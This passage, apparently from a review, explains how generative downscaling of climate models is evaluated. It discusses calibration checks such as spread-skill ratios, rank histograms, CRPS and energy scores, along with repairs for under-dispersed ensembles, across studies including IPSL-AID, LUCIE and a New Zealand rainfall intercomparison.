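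One remedy is to trust only the climate model's largest patterns. In *Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment*, Keisler, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) downscaled winds over France from a climate model with cells about 145 km wide. The model's effective resolution was about 1,200 km, so their program, SerpentFlow, kept the patterns larger than that and generated the rest. Keeping patterns down to 300 km raised the temporal correlation with the climate model from 0.89 to 0.96, but made the spatial structure less like ERA5's.

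### Coarsened truth and real model input

The simplest test averages a fine field to a coarse grid, downscales the result and compares it with the original. The true field is known at every moment, so all the calibration checks described earlier apply, but the test sets b to zero.

Real climate-model input usually has no matching truth. A free-running climate model produces its own sequence of storms, so its weather for 3 March 2015 won't match the real weather that day. *GCD* (2026), which downscales several global models with one diffusion prior, therefore compares distributions rather than individual events. Such comparisons can check the average rainfall over many years or the frequency of strong winds, but not whether the range for a particular day was right.

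Tests on coarsened data also differ in difficulty from tests that use a separate dataset as input. Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026) point out in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*, a study of West African rainfall, that a coarsened copy of the rain "already places the rain". Their own networks receive winds, temperature, humidity and pressure-level heights, and in some versions the reanalysis's estimate of the rain, so they have to work out, or correct, where the rain falls as well as its fine structure.

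### One evaluation in order

Kingston, Boucher and colleagues (2026), in *IPSL-AID*, ran most of the relevant checks on one diffusion model. They coarsened ERA5 from 0.25° to about 2.25° and used data from 2015 to 2019 to train the model to generate the difference between the original field and a smooth interpolation of the coarse one. They tested it on data from 2021, running it ten times per case for the ensemble checks.

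**Ensemble-mean error.** For temperature, a single run had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.71 K, and the average of ten runs had 0.52 K. If the runs were correct posterior samples, the mean squared error would be twice the minimum possible for a single run and 1.1 times the minimum for the average of ten, so the ratio of their RMSEs would be √(2/1.1), or about 1.35. The actual ratio was 1.37 for temperature but only 1.27 and 1.25 for the two wind components, so the wind runs probably varied too little relative to their error.

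All four spread-skill ratios (spread divided by error) were slightly below 1. Part of the shortfall comes from the formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by ten instead of nine, so even a perfect ten-member ensemble would score about 0.95. But the spread also stayed small in cases with large errors, especially for wind and rain, which the formula can't explain.

The choice of settings may have contributed. In a preliminary test on temperature, stopping the sampler at a noise level of 0.2 instead of 0.002 cut the RMSE from 0.99 to 0.76 K. The last step returns an average over the detail that the remaining noise obscures, so stopping early can lower the error by removing variation that the samples should contain.

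The rank histograms, which show where the truth ranks among the runs, were close to flat. For temperature, the truth was above the runs somewhat too often. The rain histogram had a spike at the lowest rank, which Kingston and colleagues attribute to overestimation and possibly too little spread. Dry places could account for some of the spike, because if the true rainfall is exactly zero and every run gives a trace of drizzle, the truth gets the lowest rank even though the error doesn't matter.

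The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole predicted distribution, was 0.25 K for temperature. The ensemble mean alone would have scored 0.32 K, its mean absolute error, so the spread added useful information. The score for rain, 0.04 mm per hour, looks excellent mainly because most places are dry most of the time. The ensemble mean's absolute error for rain was still 53% of the average rainfall.

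The checks so far treat each grid point separately, so they don't show whether the total rain over a river basin has the right range. You can test this by calculating the basin total in every run and ranking the true total among them. A second check is to average each run back to the coarse grid. If the input was made by coarsening the true field, these averages should be almost identical across runs, because the input fixes them.

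**Extremes.** The 99.5th percentile of rainfall was 2.43 mm per hour in ERA5, 2.45 in the diffusion model's output, 2.15 for a network that returns one answer and 1.45 in the coarse input. The diffusion model therefore produced about the right number of hours with rain this heavy. But rain this heavy falls about 44 hours a year at an average grid point, so the match is weak evidence about floods. The comparison also pools all times and places, so it doesn't test whether the heavy rain fell on the right day.

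### The LUCIE ensembles

Guan and colleagues trained two diffusion models on ERA5 fields from 2000 to 2009. One learned from pairs of coarse and fine fields. The other used diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which steers a model trained only on fine fields. They made 16 runs of each and tested them on 2010 to 2018, using both coarsened ERA5 fields and LUCIE output as inputs. The table gives the spread-skill ratios. The u-wind is the east-west component of the wind, and the v-wind is the north-south component.

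| Input and model | Temperature | u-wind | v-wind | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsened ERA5, paired model | 0.556 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.239 |
| Coarsened ERA5, DPS | 0.599 | 0.703 | 0.638 | 0.302 |
| LUCIE, paired model | 0.700 | 0.229 | 0.473 | 0.583 |
| LUCIE, DPS | 0.108 | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.418 |

Every ratio is below 1, and Guan and colleagues conclude that neither model is well calibrated. If the errors are Gaussian and unbiased, a nominal 95% interval with ratio r has coverage

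2Φ(1.96r) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 0.648 gives 80%, 0.229 gives 35% and 0.108 gives 17%. With LUCIE as input, the errors do include a bias, so the last two figures only illustrate how narrow the intervals are.

The spread-to-error ratio also doesn't show which model is better. On coarsened ERA5, DPS had ratios slightly closer to 1 for three of the four variables, but its error was much larger, and its CRPS was about twice as bad for temperature and both winds.

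Guan and colleagues also averaged the fine fields back to the coarse grid, and the paired model came closer than DPS to reproducing its input. DPS gave similar v-wind averages for ERA5 and LUCIE even though the inputs differed, so it was relying heavily on its prior. Its assumed forward operator also only approximated the averaging that produced the coarse data.

### A score for an average is not a score for a day

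For v-wind, the paired model's CRPS was 1.554 m/s with coarsened ERA5 and 0.472 m/s with LUCIE, so the worse input appears to give the better result. The paper does not state how it calculated the LUCIE score, but the score can't come from comparing individual days, because LUCIE's storms do not occur on the same dates as the real ones. For a Gaussian quantity, the best possible CRPS without any knowledge of the day's weather is σ/√π. The v-wind at a typical point varies over time with a standard deviation of about 10 m/s, which gives a CRPS of about 6 m/s.

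A comparison of nine-year averages would explain the CRPS of 0.472 with LUCIE as input, since the paired model's average v-wind field had an RMSE of 0.770 m/s. With coarsened ERA5 as input, that RMSE was only 0.176 m/s, so the CRPS of 1.554 must come from individual times. If so, the two scores measure different things and are not comparable.

A CRPS for a time-mean field can't measure accuracy on individual days, because shuffling the downscaled days would leave the mean and the score unchanged. Averaging also changes the spread-skill ratio. Suppose a sampler has the correct daily spread of 1 K but a constant bias of 0.5 K from its input. With many runs, its daily ratio is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or 0.89. In the mean of 100 independent days, the spread falls to 0.1 K but the bias stays at 0.5 K, so the ratio drops to 0.20.

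The low LUCIE ratios could therefore reflect averaging and inherited bias more than overconfidence about particular days. However, this doesn't explain the paired model's temperature ratio of 0.700, because random differences between runs should almost disappear in a nine-year mean. The ratios for coarsened ERA5 are easier to interpret and are still well below 1.

### Why the New Zealand ensembles were better calibrated

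Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results with similar methods in *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*. They compared eight models of daily rainfall over New Zealand: a U-Net, which returns a single answer; two GANs; two diffusion models; and three flow-matching models, which learn to move random noise towards realistic fields along nearly straight paths.

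Each generative model produced ten runs for every day of one simulated year. Its score is the standard deviation of the rank histogram's bars, which is zero for a flat histogram. Four of the five diffusion and flow-matching models scored 0.016 or less, and the fifth had slightly too little spread. The GANs scored 0.038 and 0.133. The truth should fall outside the range of the ten runs 18% of the time. If all the excess is shared equally between the two end bars, it does so about 25% of the time at a score of 0.016 and about 75% of the time at 0.133.

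| | LUCIE study | New Zealand study |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Temperature, two wind components and precipitation worldwide, every six hours, about 28 km | Daily rainfall over New Zealand and nearby ocean, about 12 km |
| Source of the truth | ERA5 | A regional climate model |
| Input | Coarse versions of the same four variables, from ERA5 or LUCIE | Coarsened winds, temperature and humidity from the same regional model |
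| Training data | 10 years | 137 simulated years |
| Runs per case | 16 | 10 |
| Main calibration check | Spread-skill ratio | Rank histogram |

All the New Zealand inputs were coarsened fields from the same model that supplied the truth, so the test did not include the mismatch between global and regional models. That could explain some of the difference from the results with LUCIE inputs, but it can't explain the difference from the results with coarsened ERA5 inputs, which were also free of model bias.

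More training data probably helped, but Kingston and colleagues got ratios only slightly below 1 after training on five years of ERA5. They started from a finer grid than Guan and colleagues (2.25° compared with 3.75°), so their model had less detail to supply. They also used a different network and sampler settings, so their result doesn't isolate one cause.

The metrics also weight errors differently. A rank histogram counts every miss equally, while the spread-skill ratio squares the errors, so a few badly missed storms can lower the ratio without changing the histogram much. This can't be the whole explanation, because one New Zealand flow-matching model also reached a ratio of about 1.

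The number of steps needed to reach that ratio depended on the solver, the method used to calculate the path from noise to image. The simplest solver needed more than 100 steps. One that also used the direction from the previous step needed 25, with no extra computation per step. A better solver may therefore be enough to fix an under-dispersed ensemble, and is worth trying before retraining the network.

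Good calibration did not guarantee a good climate projection. Most models underestimated how much the year's wettest day would intensify by the end of the century. The two most accurate were a flow-matching model with a heavy-tailed noise distribution and the GAN that scored 0.133. Averaged over four global models, their biases were −1.7 and 0.0 percentage points, compared with −5.3 to −6.9 for the other generative models. A planner interested in the long-term trend might reasonably choose that GAN, but its runs were almost identical, so their spread would be useless for judging the uncertainty of one day's rain.

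### Calibrated at every point, wrong for the wettest point

Flood planners often need the highest rainfall anywhere in a region. Suppose each of 100 cells has a 1% chance of more than 100 mm in a day. If heavy rain always covers the whole region, the chance that at least one cell exceeds 100 mm is 1%. If the cells are independent, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A sampler that drew the rain in each cell independently from the right distribution would have a flat rank histogram for single cells, but it would predict a flood somewhere on 63% of days instead of 1%. A sampler that made the rain too smooth would predict a flood somewhere on too few days.

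To find such errors, you take the maximum of each run over the whole region and rank the true maximum among them. The maximum of the ensemble mean can't replace this check, because averaging flattens storms that the runs put in different places. A map of each cell's 95th percentile can't replace it either, because its peaks may come from different runs and never occur together in any single run.

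In the New Zealand results, one flow-matching model, RCMFlow, had a near-flat histogram, but its average error for the wettest day of the year was about 22 mm in the historical period. That was as large as the U-Net's error, while the best flow-matching model's was about 6 mm. RCMFlow also produced too much fine-scale variation and too many days with more than 100 mm. The wettest-day values are maxima over time at each location, not over space, but they show that a histogram dominated by ordinary days can hide errors in the extremes.

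### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest fix is to change the amount of random noise the program starts from. Keisler and colleagues tested this on ERA5 winds with the fine detail removed, using ten runs per case. At the noise level used in training, the histogram was U-shaped, so the spread was too small. Multiplying the noise by 1.1 made the histogram nearly flat, while multiplying it by 1.2 gave too much spread and less plausible winds.

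This needs no retraining, and a run covering 100 years takes about ten minutes. But Keisler and colleagues chose the factor and judged its effect on the same years, 2000 to 2020, so the result needs to be confirmed on other years. They also used reanalysis as input, and the best factor for climate-model input could be different. More noise can't remove an inherited bias. If an ensemble has too little spread only in difficult weather, using one factor for all cases can't correct it.

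For DPS, you can instead change how strongly the program follows the input. Guan and colleagues did not test a range of settings, partly because of the computing time required. Ten years of output took 64 GPU-hours with DPS, compared with 3.5 for the paired model.

Another approach is to train for the right spread from the start. Suppose a network's runs have mean μ and variance s², and its loss is the squared error of the average of K runs. For a true value x, the expected loss is

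(μ − x)² + s²/K

Any variation between runs raises this loss, so training pushes s towards zero. Averaging more runs weakens this effect, but variation never lowers the loss, as Sagna and colleagues note about their own GAN, which uses K = 8. The New Zealand GANs fit this pattern. The one with almost identical runs used K = 1 and the other averaged several, although the two also differed in design.

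EnScale uses the energy score, which extends CRPS from single numbers to whole fields:

ES = E‖X̂ − x‖ − ½ E‖X̂ − X̂′‖

As in CRPS, the second term lowers the score when two independent outputs differ, and the correct distribution has the lowest average score. In the four-pixel example with even odds, the correct posterior scores 10. A sampler that sets each pixel to 0 or 20 by a separate coin toss scores about 13.4, although its CRPS for each pixel is the best possible. The energy score can therefore penalise wrong combinations of pixel values during training.

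EnScale also deals with the mismatch between models. One network generates plausible coarse regional fields from the global model's output, and others double the resolution four times, from 8×8 to 128×128. Schillinger and colleagues report that it needs about a tenth of the computation of leading alternatives. However, EnScale requires existing regional simulations driven by global models, which take a lot of computation to produce. It also learns the systematic behavior of those regional models, including their errors.

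Giving rare events more weight in training is a different kind of repair. In *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this for HRRRCast, which forecasts weather over the United States on a 3 km grid. They weighted squared errors for extreme rain and radar echoes up to three times as heavily as those for common values. This improved forecasts of intense events, but such weights can distort probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 30 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 3 mm, the true average. With triple weight on the heavy rain, it becomes 7.5 mm, as though the chance of rain were 25%.

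Forecasters can check for this distortion because they can soon compare every forecast with observations. Over seven months, the average of HRRRCast's runs matched observed radar echoes better than the operational physics-based model did for storms up to a fairly high intensity. A single run did slightly worse than that model on the most intense of these storms. The score counts hits, misses and false alarms, so a separate check is needed to show whether rain forecast with a 25% chance falls a quarter of the time.
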